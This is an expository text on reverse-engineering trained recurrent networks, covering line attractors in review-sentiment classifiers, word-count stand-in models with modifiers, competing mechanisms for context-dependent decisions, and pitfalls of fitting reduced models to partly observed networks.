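Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained four types of recurrent network on three collections: 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 IMDB film reviews, and 11,855 sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Three types, including the LSTM and the simpler GRU, had gates, and the fourth was an ordinary recurrent network without them.

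In the LSTM trained on Yelp, two or three principal components captured about 90 per cent of the variance in activity. When the researchers started the network from random states it had visited and gave it no input, its state nearly stopped changing within a few steps. A search found about 500 approximate fixed points along a curve whose main direction matched the readout. The slowest mode, with a memory time of around 1,000 words, also pointed along the curve.

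Positive and negative words pushed the state in opposite directions along the selection vector, while neutral words had little effect. This held across the fixed points, as it must if the network is summing word weights. The researchers chose the positive and negative words by their weights in a separately trained bag-of-words model, so the result also links the network's responses to individual words with the weights in that model.

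The other architectures and collections gave much the same picture. One exception was the ungated network trained on Yelp, which had an unstable oscillation.

### Why the linearised network fails and a trained linear model succeeds

To measure the error of the linear approximation, the researchers took the LSTM's true state at each step, found the nearest fixed point, and used the Jacobians there to predict the next state. The prediction typically missed by about 10 per cent of the length of the state vector. A single word may also move the state by only a small fraction of its length, so the error should be compared with the error from predicting no change at all.

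The approximation did much worse when it ran on its own predictions. Small errors built up, the trajectories diverged, and the linearised LSTM classified reviews far less accurately than the original. Yet a linear model trained directly on the task was only around 3 per cent worse than the LSTM.

The error e of a linearised network follows the rule

eₜ₊₁ ≈ A eₜ + εₜ

where εₜ is the new error at step t. *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics* (2026) makes the same split for neural networks that simulate physical systems, and points out that training controls only the new error. The Jacobian determines whether old errors fade, and along a line attractor they do not.

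No choice of weights lets a linear model avoid this problem. In *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, Chung, Choi and Kim (2026) proved that if an affine update (a linear map plus a constant) leaves two stored states unchanged, it also preserves the difference between them. It therefore cannot shrink an error in the direction that separates them. An LSTM with an exact line attractor could not correct errors along the line either, but its own updates contain no approximation error.

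If the one-step errors all point the same way, the total error grows in proportion to the number of steps; if they are random, it grows with the square root of that number, as *Flow map learning in nonlinear vector autoregressive models* (2026) explains. Over a Yelp review of average length, 175 words, the total would reach 175 times the one-step error if the errors all point the same way and about 13 times if they are random. Linearisation errors are probably partly systematic, because a response curve bends the same way each time the network passes the same point.

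One remedy is to recompute the Jacobian as the state moves, but each update requires the original network's equations, so the result is less of a simplification. In an example from *A Control-Theoretic Approximation to Predictive Coding Dynamics* (2026), a nonlinear network could run for about 25 steps from its fixed point before linearisation caused a significant error, though that figure applies to one network and one perturbation.

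Linearising the LSTM tests whether the Jacobians at its fixed points describe its dynamics accurately enough to replace it, so the linearised model's poor performance is not evidence that the task needs nonlinear dynamics. Training a linear model directly tests whether a linear model can do the task at all. The trained model need not resemble the LSTM, and its good performance is therefore not evidence that the LSTM is nearly linear.

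The task also leaves little room for a nonlinear network to improve on a linear model. In the same paper, bag of words reached 93.37 per cent accuracy on Yelp, compared with 95.05 for the LSTM. On IMDB it reached 88.53 per cent and beat all four recurrent networks.

Linear models are at a greater disadvantage when a network has to store discrete items. Chung and colleagues trained networks to track the running parity of sequences of up to 60 inputs. A tanh network remained at least 90 per cent accurate on sequences of 1,000 inputs, the longest they tested. A two-layer linear network stayed that accurate only up to 100 inputs, and a single-layer one failed to learn the task. A nonlinear network can correct small errors by making each stored state an attractor. But some affine networks whose weights varied with the input also stayed that accurate up to 1,000 inputs, so errors do not always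 ruin the answer within a practical length.

### What the word count leaves out

If a network only adds up word weights, shuffling the words of a review should not change its output. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo tested this on the trained networks. The GRU's accuracy on Yelp fell by about 4 percentage points, to near that of a bag-of-words model. The other gated networks lost a similar amount, but the ungated network's accuracy hardly changed. A sum of word weights may therefore describe the ungated network almost completely, but not the gated ones.

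To find out how gated networks use word order, researchers first trained one on an invented language. Ordinary words had values between −2 and +2. One modifier, like "extremely", doubled the value of the next word, and another, like "not", reversed the sign of the next four. The trained network stored the running total of these values as a position along a line attractor. A modifier pushed the state off the line for as long as it applied, either one step or four, and during that time a word had a different effect on the output than it would have had without the modifier.

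In terms of the linear model, the input Jacobian B was no longer constant, so they could look for modifiers in the GRU trained on Yelp by measuring changes in B. For each of the 10,000 most common words, they started the network on the line attractor, gave it that word, and measured how much B changed. The largest changes came from words such as "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", along with less obvious ones such as "zero" and "poisoning".

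Two dimensions captured 96.2 per cent of the variance in the modifiers' displacement away from the line. Negating words such as "not" lay on one side of this plane and intensifying words such as "extremely" on the other. Displacements decayed with average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 words in the two directions. The first two principal components of the network's overall activity did not show these movements, so a reduced network built from those components would have left them out.

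The researchers then removed the modifier subspace from the original GRU by setting the part of its state in the three leading modifier directions to zero at every step. The network could still add up positive and negative words, but "not" and "extremely" no longer changed the effect of the words that followed. Accuracy on the test reviews fell by about as much as when the words were shuffled. Removing a random three-dimensional subspace had almost no effect.

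Random directions usually contain little of a network's activity, so a subspace with the same variance would have been a stricter control. But general damage to the state would probably have disrupted the running total too, so the selective loss of context is good causal evidence that the GRU uses these directions to process modifiers. It also makes the shuffling result easier to interpret, because shuffled reviews are unlike anything in training and might have impaired the network's performance for other reasons.

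Two smaller effects depended on a word's position in the review. The GRU's initial state lay off the line, where it amplified the first few words as an intensifier would. Removing the modifier component from this state lowered test accuracy by 0.17 percentage points, or 68 reviews. The last words also counted extra because their immediate effect on the output had not yet decayed, as with "noisy" in the invented review. Adding 50 blank inputs to the end of each review let this effect decay and lowered accuracy by 0.05 points, or 20 reviews.

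### A word-count model with modifiers

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo next turned this account into a stand-in for the network. They found that they could approximate the changing input Jacobian by

B(x) ≈ B* + Σₚ [vₚ · (x − x*)] Cₚ

where B* is its value on the line attractor, each vₚ is a modifier direction, and each Cₚ is a fixed matrix. The further a modifier pushes the state along vₚ, the more Cₚ alters the effect of the next word. Three such terms captured 98 per cent of the variation in B across modifiers. This suggests a bag-of-words model with a second set of word weights, γ, which applies only after a modifier. In outline, the score of a review is

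b + Σₜ [β(uₜ) + h(t) γ(uₜ)]

Each modifier adds its own strength to h, and this effect decays exponentially over the following words. Suppose "bad" has β = −2 and γ = −2. It contributes −3 after "extremely", when h = 0.5, and +1 after "not", when h = −1.5.

Their full model had 400 modifiers and three sets of modifier weights, as well as terms for the beginning and end of the review. They trained it on the reviews, without copying any weights from the GRU. These are the test accuracies in per cent:

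| Model | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.57 | 89.47 |
| With modifiers that rescale the ordinary word weights | 94.76 | 89.90 |
| With modifiers that have their own word weights | 95.40 | 90.68 |
| With beginning and end terms as well | 95.63 | 90.75 |
| Ungated recurrent network | 92.96 | 89.55 |
| GRU | 95.84 | 89.63 |
| LSTM | 95.05 | 91.59 |

On Yelp, the GRU beats bag of words by 2.27 points, and the full model recovers 2.06 of them, or about 90 per cent. Most of the gain comes from adding modifiers, which also caused the largest loss when the researchers removed them from the GRU.

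The two models have similar accuracy but may make mistakes on different reviews, so accuracy alone doesn't determine how often they disagree. The full model misclassifies 4.37 per cent of the Yelp reviews and the GRU 4.16 per cent. If they never misclassified the same review, they would disagree on 8.53 per cent of all reviews.

### When the stand-in does better than the original

On IMDB, the full word-count model scored 90.75 per cent and the GRU 89.63 per cent, so the word-count model is clearly sufficient for the task. But its higher score counts against it as a copy of the GRU, because a faithful copy would reproduce the GRU's errors. The word-count model must have correctly classified some reviews that the GRU got wrong, amounting to at least 1.12 per cent of all reviews.

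The usual measure of success is also uninformative on IMDB, because the GRU had hardly any advantage to explain. It beat plain bag of words by only 0.16 points, while the full stand-in model beat bag of words by 1.28, so the stand-in "recovers" eight times the GRU's advantage.

A likely reason is that the GRU did not learn the task as well as it could have. IMDB has a tenth as many reviews as the Yelp collection, and a flexible network can overfit a small collection. The word-count model has the useful structure built in, and its designers also reduced overfitting by randomly dropping words during training. The GRU's score on IMDB rose from 86.86 per cent in the 2019 paper to 89.63 a year later, and the LSTM's rose from 86.93 to 91.59. These changes are larger than the full model's lead over the GRU, so the ranking of stand-in and original may depend more on how each was trained than on their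 mechanisms. The later LSTM also scored higher than the stand-in, so the stand-in does not capture everything that recurrent networks can learn from IMDB reviews.

### More than one running total

A network needs only one dimension to keep a count of positive against negative words. *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* (Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues, 2020) extended the analysis to tasks with more than two possible answers. A network that sorted news articles into three categories had two slow modes and a roughly triangular sheet of fixed points, with one corner per category. Words such as "football" pushed the state towards the sports corner. Two dimensions are enough because only the differences between the three categories' evidence totals matter. In general, N separate categories need N − 1 dimensions.

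Networks can use fewer slow modes if the categories are related. Networks that predicted star ratings from one to five used two, not four. Aitken and colleagues could predict such reductions before looking inside a network, using a singular value decomposition of how often each word occurred in each category. A stand-in for these networks is still a word-count model, but with several weights per word. The dimension depends on training as well as the data, because stronger penalties on large weights could reduce it.

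Naiman and Azencot (2021), in *A Koopman Approach to Understanding Sequence Neural Models*, reported more than one slow direction even when reviews were classified only as positive or negative. They recorded the states of a GRU trained on IMDB and fitted a single matrix that predicted each state from the one before, rather than calculating Jacobians at fixed points. The matrix had four eigenvalues with magnitude above 0.99. Two of their directions responded to positive words and the other two to negative words.

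The disagreement with the single line attractor account is partly about which modes to count as slow. The four memory times are about 10,000, 285, 172 and 172 words. Maheswaranathan and colleagues had also found more than one slow mode, but chose to analyse only the slowest.

Classifications from the predicted states agreed with the GRU's on more than 99 per cent of test reviews. But the matrix always started from the GRU's true state and predicted only one step ahead, so its errors could not build up. It also received no information about the next word. One more word rarely changes the classification of a long review, so copying the previous state might have scored nearly as well. Despite the high agreement, the matrix predicted the state itself rather poorly. The average squared error was 0.095 of the squared length of the state, which corresponds to a typical error of about 31 per cent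 of its length.

### Switching between linearisations

No single linearisation describes a network with several separate attractors everywhere. Using the Jacobians of the nearest fixed point still lets errors build up, and the nearest point isn't always the right one. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, trained a second network that receives the replacement model's current state at each step and outputs an expansion point. The replacement model then takes one linear step using the original network's Jacobians at that point.

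They trained the original network and the stand-in together. The loss rewarded both for solving the task, and penalised differences between their states and expansion points that were not close to fixed points of the original. The stand-in could then run through whole 25-step trials without correction. Its error was well below the standard method's, even though the standard method started from the true state at every step.

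However, joint training can change the network under study. In the three-channel pulse-memory task, a GRU trained in the usual way had attractors and saddles arranged much as Sussillo and Barak had found. The jointly trained GRU had eight marginally stable points, with two or three eigenvalues close to 1, and no such saddles. When Smith and colleagues started joint training from the ordinary GRU's weights, its saddles disappeared too. The linear model is therefore an accurate description of a new network, but it is not evidence about how the ordinary GRU switches between memories.

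In the context-dependent decision task, the jointly trained network had largely the same fixed points as an ordinarily trained one. Each context had a line attractor, and in each the selection vector was nearly perpendicular to the irrelevant signal. The result can be extended to ordinarily trained networks because of this similarity.

Such models can also be less linear than they seem. The network that sets the expansion point is nonlinear, and it may do an important part of the computation by controlling when the model switches. Some recent models for reconstructing dynamical systems keep the recurrent step strictly linear during training and put all the nonlinearity in the readout. But when the model runs alone, its output becomes its next input, so the complete loop is nonlinear and can be chaotic, as *Parallel-in-Time Training of Recurrent Neural Networks for Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*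 (2026) explains.

### Distillation to two latent variables

Distillation trains a small network to imitate a large one. *Reverse-engineering Recurrent Neural Network solutions to a hierarchical inference task for mice* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2020) used it to reduce a network of 50 units to two. The original network had to report whether a noisy stimulus was on the left or the right. Within each block of 20 to 100 trials, one side was correct 80 per cent of the time, and the favoured side switched between blocks without warning. The network therefore had to collect evidence quickly about the current stimulus and slowly about the block.

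Two directions in the original network's activity tracked these two quantities. The researchers projected the activity onto them and trained a two-unit tanh network to reproduce the result from the same inputs. Its recurrent weights were

```
stimulus:   0.54   0.31
block:      0.19   0.84
```

where the first column multiplies the previous stimulus estimate and the second the previous block estimate. The positive weights between the units mean that each estimate reinforces the other. Near zero, where tanh is almost linear, the matrix has eigenvalues of about 0.98 and 0.40, which give memory times of about 40 steps and one step. Fiete Lab's *Long overdue* (2021), a summary from the group behind the study, describes the trained networks' solutions as simple linear filters over time.

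With a suitable readout size, which the fit to activity did not determine, the two-unit network got 86.87 per cent of trials right, against 85.50 for the original. The network answers once its confidence passes a threshold, so a smaller readout can delay the answer until more evidence has accumulated. The original tended to answer too early when the stimulus was weak, and the two-unit network may have done better just by answering later.

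Schaeffer and colleagues also trained a two-unit network directly on the task, but it never learned to recognise the blocks, even with four times as many training steps. The distilled network did recognise them, so two units were enough, but training on the correct answers alone did not produce suitable weights. With the reviews, by contrast, the linear model trained on the task did well and the one derived from the network failed. A reduced network may fail because of its weights even when its mechanism is right, so researchers should try more than one way of setting the weights before they reject the mechanism.

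## Different mechanisms that produce the same behaviour

A reduced network can also match the original network's behaviour while using a different mechanism. So if a reduced network that has only mechanism M matches the original, researchers can't conclude from the match alone that the original uses M.

How much a match adds depends on the rivals. If R is a rival mechanism, Bayes' rule gives

odds of M over R after the match = odds before × P(match | original uses M) / P(match | original uses R)

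Suppose the reduced network would match the original nine times in ten if the original used mechanism M. If it would match just as often when the original used mechanism R, the likelihood ratio is 1 and a match doesn't change the odds of M against R. If it would match only once in ten under R, a match multiplies those odds by nine.

A flexible fit pushes this ratio towards 1 because, by the approximation theorem, it is almost certain to match. A match from a strict design is usually stronger evidence, but strictness doesn't help if the researcher compares the networks on a measure where M and R agree.

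### Two ways to remember a sign

Different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour even in a network described by the rank-one equation dκ/dt = −κ + ρ tanh κ. Suppose a pulse sets κ to 0.3 or −0.3, and the network must report the pulse's sign after a delay of 10 time constants.

With ρ = 2, κ moves to the stable state on its side of zero. With ρ = 1, the only fixed point is at zero. The feedback almost cancels the decay near this point, leaving dκ/dt ≈ −κ³/3, and κ returns to zero so slowly that its sign is still clear after the delay.

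| | ρ = 2 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed points | Two stable, one unstable | One, with slow flow around it |
| κ after a pulse to 0.3 and the delay | 1.9 | 0.24 |
| Answer from the sign of κ | Positive | Positive |
| κ just after a push of −0.5 | 1.4 | −0.26 |
| Answer after the push | Positive | Negative |
| κ after a pulse to 0.6 and the delay | 1.9 | 0.33 |

Both networks answer every ordinary trial correctly, so their accuracy on these trials gives no reason to prefer one mechanism to the other. After the push, the ρ = 2 network returns to its stable state, but nothing restores the old value in the ρ = 1 network, so it gives the wrong answer. Noise during the delay could have the same effect as the push.

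As the last row shows, the ρ = 2 network ends in the same state after a small pulse and a large one, but the ρ = 1 network retains some information about the pulse's size. A task that required the network to compare the sizes of two pulses would therefore have distinguished these mechanisms, which a task that depends only on the pulses' signs cannot do.

### Three ways to ignore a signal

In the context-dependent decision task, a pulse of evidence causes a lasting shift of s·i along the line attractor, where s is the selection vector and i is the initial change in firing rates. This initial change is the input vector with each entry multiplied by that unit's gain. The task requires s·i to be larger when the signal is relevant than when it is irrelevant, and either vector could change between contexts to produce this difference.

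Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, divided the difference between the two contexts into two terms:

Δ(s·i) = s̄·Δi + Δs·ī

where Δ means the relevant context minus the irrelevant one and a bar means the average of the two. The first term is input modulation and the second is selection vector modulation. They also split input modulation into a direct part, in which i changes along the line attractor, and an indirect part, in which it changes perpendicular to the line.

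Here is an invented example of each in two dimensions, where the first coordinate is position along the line:

| Solution | i when relevant | i when irrelevant | s when relevant | s when irrelevant | Immediate shift along the line | Lasting shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct input modulation | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 or 0 | 1 or 0 |
| Indirect input modulation | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 in both | 1 or 0 |
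| Selection vector modulation | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 in both | 1 or 0 |

All three networks eventually add up the relevant signal and ignore the other, but they differ in where context acts. Selection vector modulation requires context to change the recurrent dynamics of the region that makes the decision, while input modulation would allow context to act earlier, for example in a sensory region.

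Zhang and colleagues produced networks at both extremes. They trained 100 rank-one networks of 512 units, and in every one the selection vector kept its direction across contexts while the input directions changed. This has to happen at rank one. In terms of firing rates, the recurrent Jacobian is

A = −1 + (1/N) G m nᵀ

where 1 is the identity matrix and G is a diagonal matrix of the units' gains. Multiplying A on the left by nᵀ gives a multiple of nᵀ, whatever the gains are, so the selection vector always points along n. The context cues change the gains but not n, which leaves only input modulation.

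They then built 100 rank-three networks by hand, each with 30,000 units in three populations. In these networks, each signal first reaches its own latent variable in the same way in both contexts. The cues change the gains of the two populations that pass these variables on to the decision, so only the relevant signal reaches it. The selection vector therefore changes while the input directions stay fixed. Both kinds of network did the task, and their trial-averaged activity looked alike. The irrelevant signal was visible in both, because input modulation only has to remove it from the direction of s and can leave it in other directions.

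A rank-one network fitted to recorded activity will use input modulation whatever mechanism the original network uses, because rank-one networks can't implement the alternative. Valente and colleagues found the predicted gain changes in their original artificial networks, which independently supports input modulation there. The rank-one fits to monkey recordings have no comparable support, so they are not evidence for input modulation over selection vector modulation.

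Whether context appears to change the input vector or the selection vector depends partly on the choice of coordinates. If the network's state is described by activations instead of firing rates, a pulse always moves it along the same input vector, so any effect of context has to appear in the selection vector, s. Mante and others used activations in their 2013 analysis of the macaque task and concluded that trained networks change the selection vector. Pagan and colleagues repeated the analysis with firing rates, which allow either vector to change. Their 1,000 trained networks still clustered near pure selection vector modulation, so the original conclusion about trained networks largely held.

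With this decomposition, Pagan and colleagues could engineer networks with any mixture of the three solutions. The averaged activity of all these networks qualitatively resembled the recordings from monkeys and rats. The earlier match between trained networks and monkeys was therefore not evidence that the brain uses selection vector modulation rather than the other two solutions.

### Different solutions in different rats

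Pagan and colleagues trained rats on a version of the task in which the evidence came as brief, randomly timed sounds. They recorded 3,495 neurons in two frontal regions of seven rats and estimated how a single sound moved activity along the line attractor. They chose this measure because the solutions differ on it. The effect of context appears immediately with direct input modulation, but starts at zero and grows with the other two solutions.

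The timing varied considerably between rats, and even between location and pitch in the same rat, although all the rats performed well. These differences could be measurement error, but the theory also predicts how they should affect behaviour. If the effect of context grows slowly, it has no time to develop for a sound just before the decision, so context should hardly change that sound's influence on the choice. If the effect is immediate, context should change the influence of late sounds as much as that of early ones.

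Pagan and colleagues tested this using sounds from the first half of each trial for the neural measure and sounds from the second half for the behavioural one. The theory predicted a negative correlation between the two measures, and the correlation was −0.73. This is good evidence that the rats used different solutions. However, the timing cannot distinguish indirect input modulation from selection vector modulation, because both effects grow from zero.

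### The same activity in every unit

A more detailed comparison of activity might show which mechanism a network uses. Zhang and colleagues tried this with full-rank networks of 128 units. They measured the effective dimension of the connectivity, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. Singular values of 4, 1 and 0.2, for example, give a rank of three but an effective dimension of about 1.07. The share of selection vector modulation rose with effective dimension (rank correlation 0.92).

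The share of selection vector modulation also rose with the variety of the units' responses to a pulse. Units in networks with low effective dimension mostly followed either the input or the accumulated evidence, while in high-dimensional networks some responses rose and then fell. An index of this additional activity had a rank correlation of 0.90 with that share. But the index no longer worked when the networks included units that were active but contributed nothing to the task, and real brains probably contain a lot of such activity.

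They also built two networks that cannot be told apart by comparing their activity. In both networks, two latent variables each carry a copy of signal 1. One copy is present in both contexts, while the other is present only when signal 1 is relevant. In the first network, the decision variable receives the context-dependent copy through a connection of constant strength. In the second, it receives the copy that is always present, through a connection that works only in the relevant context. Because both copies exist in both networks, each unit has the same activity as its counterpart. But the first network uses input modulation for signal 1, and the second uses selection vector modulation.

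A perfect fit to every unit in either network would therefore be compatible with both mechanisms. Removing the copy that depends on context could distinguish them, because it should stop the first network from using signal 1 and leave the second almost unaffected.

The two linear rank-one networks that Ger and Barak constructed are a milder case. Besides the four overlaps that determine its output, six quantities affect how such a network learns: the overlap of the input vector with m, the overlap of n with the readout, and the lengths of the four vectors. The networks differed in some of these six, so when training resumed, only one went through a long plateau before improving.

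With nonlinear units, the activity depends on more of the connectivity. The lengths of m and the input vector, and their overlap, now affect the units' gains and therefore the activity. The overlap of n with the readout and the lengths of those two vectors remain hidden. Ger and Barak simulated ten pairs of networks that started out identical. One member of each pair first learned pulse memory and the other learned to integrate a stimulus, and then both learned the same third task. A classifier could still identify which task a network had learned first from the hidden quantities, even with some noise added. It did no better than chance when it used the quantities that affect the output.

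Ger and Barak's linear networks have the same latent dynamics and path from input to output, unlike the pair that Zhang and colleagues built. A researcher who matched one of Ger and Barak's networks would be right about its dynamics but could still be wrong about its connections and how it would learn.

### Several ways to wait

In the previous examples, a designer had to construct the competing mechanisms. Ordinary training can also produce different mechanisms for the same task. Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025) found this in *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, using a simple task. The network starts in a given state and must keep its output at 0 for a delay, then switch it to 1 for a short response period.

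Some rank-two networks of 100 units, trained on this task with a delay of 75 milliseconds, learned to pass through a region of slow points, where activity lingered until it was time to respond. Others learned a limit cycle, a closed loop that activity keeps going round, and responded when activity reached the right part of the loop. Both kinds of network produced the correct output, and in both the units fired in sequence during the trial. The difference appeared only when the networks kept running after the trial. Activity in the slow-point networks settled at a fixed point, while the limit-cycle networks repeated the whole sequence.

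The learning rate partly determined which mechanism a network learned. The lowest rates led to slow points and higher ones to limit cycles. In a simplified model, Kurtkaya and colleagues calculated that the highest learning rate at which slow points can form falls with the fourth or fifth power of the delay, so doubling the delay would lower this limit by a factor of 16 to 32. One network changed mechanism during training, as its line of slow points gradually bent into a cycle.

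The mechanism also depended on whether the task included 30 milliseconds of waiting after the response. Most networks trained with this pause learned limit cycles, while activity in those trained without it typically converged to stable points. An experimenter might add such a pause for practical reasons. If the original network were trained with the pause and the reduced network without it, the two could easily learn different mechanisms despite having the same rank and performing equally well.

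Fixed points and slow points can also be hard to tell apart during a short trial. Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost mechanism*, studied this using the equation

dκ/dt = r + κ²

If r is slightly negative, there is a stable fixed point at κ just below zero and an unstable one just above. As r increases to zero, the two points merge, and when r is positive there is no fixed point. But the flow near κ = 0 is still slow, and this slow region is called a ghost of the fixed points.

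Suppose κ starts at zero and the output switches on when κ reaches 1. With r = −0.01, κ settles at −0.1 and the output never switches on. With r = 0.01, κ stays near zero for a while and then rises, reaching 1 after about 14.7 time units. In a trial of 10 units, neither network's output switches on. A search that accepts slow points with q up to 10⁻⁴, as Sussillo and Barak did in one analysis, would find a point near zero in both cases, since q at the ghost is only 5 × 10⁻⁵. The researcher would need a longer trial or a stricter threshold to discover that only the network with r = −0.01 can hold its state indefinitely.

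### Several mechanisms in one network

More than one mechanism can produce the same behaviour. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, Yamaguti and Nakamura trained 20 networks of 100 units to switch between four rhythms, the slowest at 4–7 cycles per second and the fastest at 30–50. A brief pulse told the network which rhythm to produce, and the output was the average firing rate. All 20 networks learned the task.

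The networks switched rhythms in three ways, often in combination. Different units could become active. The network's average activity could shift, moving the network near another unstable fixed point with a different oscillation frequency. Or the units could keep oscillating but change their relative timing, so that some frequencies cancelled in the average.

The mixture varied between training runs. The correlation between the units' amplitudes in the two fastest rhythms ranged from 0.46 to 0.92. At the high end, largely the same units produced both rhythms, so a change of active units could not explain the switch. In one network with a large overlap, the fixed points for the two rhythms had unstable oscillations at 27.7 and 34.4 cycles per second, each within the band for its rhythm. A reduced network that only shifted its average activity might describe this network well but miss much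 of what happened in another.

All the networks also relied on the units that learned the shortest time constants to produce the fast rhythms. When Yamaguti and Nakamura froze the fastest tenth of the units at their average firing rates, both fast rhythms virtually disappeared in the typical network. When they froze the slowest tenth instead, the fastest rhythm kept 96 per cent of its power and the second fastest 79 per cent. It is therefore much safer to claim that these networks need fast units for fast rhythms than to claim how any one of them switches.

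### When most of the units are missing

When most units are unrecorded, as in brain recordings, a model can fit the data very well and still have the wrong mechanism. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, using two linear networks that add up an input over time.

The first network was a line attractor, and the second was a feedforward chain, in which each pattern of activity excites the next and none excites itself. A chain stores information by passing it along, so its memory lasts only about as many time constants as the chain has stages. All the eigenvalues of its recurrent weights are zero, so it has no line attractor, although it can hold information as a line attractor does for that limited time.

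Qian and colleagues recorded 5 per cent of the units in each network and fitted a linear model with five latent dimensions to each recording. Both fits reproduced the recorded activity very well, and both had a line attractor. Earlier work had treated a network as an approximate line attractor if its longest memory time was more than twice the next longest, and in both fits the ratio was above 64. But the chain actually has no line attractor, and its fitted flow looked quite different from the true one.

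A five-stage chain can hold a memory for only about five time constants, so a five-dimensional model can reproduce a longer memory only if activity along one of its directions decays very slowly.

An even smaller example shows how hidden units can create a slow direction. Take two linear units that receive independent noise of equal strength. Unit 1 excites unit 2 with weight 10, and there are no other connections. Displacements in this network fade within a few time constants. Now suppose that a researcher records only unit 2 and fits a single unit with a self-connection a, assuming the correct noise strength. With unlimited data, the formula that Qian and colleagues derived gives

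a = 10² / (2 + 10²) ≈ 0.98

and a memory time of 1/(1 − a), or 51 time constants. The hidden input makes unit 2 fluctuate far more than its own noise could. A single unit can produce such large fluctuations only by decaying slowly, so the fit turns an unseen input into a memory. In this case, the researcher could discover the mistake by checking how quickly the recorded fluctuations fade.

Qian and colleagues found that when the connections between units were symmetric, partial recordings did not create false attractors, and a real line attractor remained visible. False attractors arise when activity flows mainly in one direction, as in the chain, and this can also happen in low-rank networks. In nonlinear low-rank networks, partial observation could add stable fixed points and limit cycles that the full network did not have.

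Valente and colleagues' rank-one fits still reproduced activity accurately with as little as 1 per cent of the units, but this doesn't guarantee that the fits have the right attractors. According to *Latent computing by biological neural networks*, latent dynamics estimated from a very sparse sample could differ widely from the true ones, even if a researcher knew the true connection vectors of the recorded neurons.

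Repeated fits can agree because they share a bias, as the fits to partly observed chains do, so agreement does not show that they have found the true mechanism. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) tested whether models trained on current and voltage could recover the hidden states and dynamics of the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, the standard description of how a nerve cell fires. Adding current branches made the fitted descriptions vary less, but this did not establish that they had recovered the dynamics.

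### When trained networks converge

Trained networks may be less varied than these examples suggest. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan and others trained networks with different architectures on the same tasks and compared them. The shape of the activity differed between architectures, but the arrangement of the fixed points was often the same. The review classifiers, most of which had a line attractor, fit this pattern.

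If networks trained on a task usually use the same mechanism, the case for that mechanism is considerably stronger. Suppose a researcher examines 100 independently trained networks and finds that 95 use mechanism M. The odds that another network trained in the same way uses M are then about 19 to 1, before anyone builds a reduced network. If a reduced network based on M reproduces the trained network's behaviour, but one based on a rival mechanism would do so too, the odds stay at 19 to 1. The conclusion that the network uses M is then fairly safe, but mainly because of the survey.

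Such a survey must use the same training conditions as the original. Ger and Barak say it is well documented that different solutions can perform equally well, and cite *Measuring and controlling solution degeneracy across task-trained recurrent neural networks* (Huang and others, 2025), where "degeneracy" refers to this variety. In the waiting task, a different learning rate or a short pause changed the usual mechanism. A hundred networks trained with one learning rate could all share a mechanism and still be weak evidence about a network trained with another.

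Networks can also have the same fixed points but differ in the rest of the mechanism. The rank-one and rank-three networks that Zhang and colleagues studied both have a line attractor in each context, so fixed points alone would not distinguish them, but they select the relevant signal in different ways. The finding of universal fixed points is therefore compatible with the variety of mechanisms that Pagan and colleagues described. It gives much stronger support to the claim that a network stores evidence along a line than to a claim about how evidence reaches that line.

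Knowing which neurons are connected can rule out some rival mechanisms before a model is fitted. In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026), researchers fitted models to a simulated zebrafish whose wiring they knew. One group of its neurons depended on input from another. An unconstrained model largely missed this input and accounted for the activity through false recurrent dynamics within the first group. When disturbed, it produced oscillations that were absent in the simulated fish. The researchers then gave another model a map showing which connections existed between the two groups, but not their strengths. This model recovered the signs and the pattern of strengths, and after a disturbance it returned to normal much as the simulated fish did.

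Researchers usually have neither a complete wiring map of a real brain nor a survey of comparable networks. Trained artificial networks are a poor substitute for such a survey because they can miss solutions that animals use. In the context-dependent task, a thousand trained networks clustered around one solution, although experiments on only seven rats revealed several.

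## Testing the reduced network's predictions in the original network

A survey of trained networks can show which mechanism is common, but not which one a particular network uses. If the original network is artificial, researchers can test this directly by running it on the same trials as the reduced network, comparing the two networks' dynamics, and then disturbing both in the same way.

### Comparing errors and fixed points

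The easiest test is to give both networks the same inputs, including the noise, and compare their answers trial by trial. Suppose each network gets 950 of 1,000 trials right. If their errors were unrelated, they would share only two or three errors but still agree on about 905 trials, so 90 per cent agreement would be no evidence of a shared mechanism. Finding that 40 of each network's 50 errors fell on the same trials would be much better evidence.

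Some errors are uninformative even when both networks make them. In the context-dependent decision task, noise sometimes gives the cued signal the wrong average sign, and any network that adds up the signal correctly will then answer wrongly. Researchers should exclude those trials and compare the networks' errors on the rest. For example, a network that selects signals by shifting a threshold may respond wrongly to a strong burst in the irrelevant signal, whereas a network that lowers the gain for that signal should do so less often. If the original network makes no errors, as in the full-rank networks that Valente and colleagues trained, researchers can weaken the signals until it does.

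Different mechanisms can still fail on the same trials, but comparing their fixed points may distinguish them. Researchers should search both networks for fixed points under the same constant inputs, from comparable starting states and with the same threshold for slow points. They can then compare the number of fixed points, their positions, and the number of unstable directions at each. For example, this would distinguish the one-bit memories with ρ = 2 and ρ = 1.

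To compare positions, researchers need a map between the two state spaces. If the reduced network has one unit for each original unit, they can compare coordinates directly. If it has only two latent variables, they have to fit a map from a plane into the original's state space, and a flexible map can make unrelated points coincide. Even a linear map with an offset can send any three points that don't lie on a line to any other three, so a match between three positions would not be evidence. The eigenvalues at each fixed point avoid this problem because a smooth change of coordinates leaves them unchanged. A 500-unit original has 500 eigenvalues at each fixed point, but only the slow and unstable ones need to match. In a rank-R network that obeys the rate equation, all but R of the eigenvalues are exactly −1.

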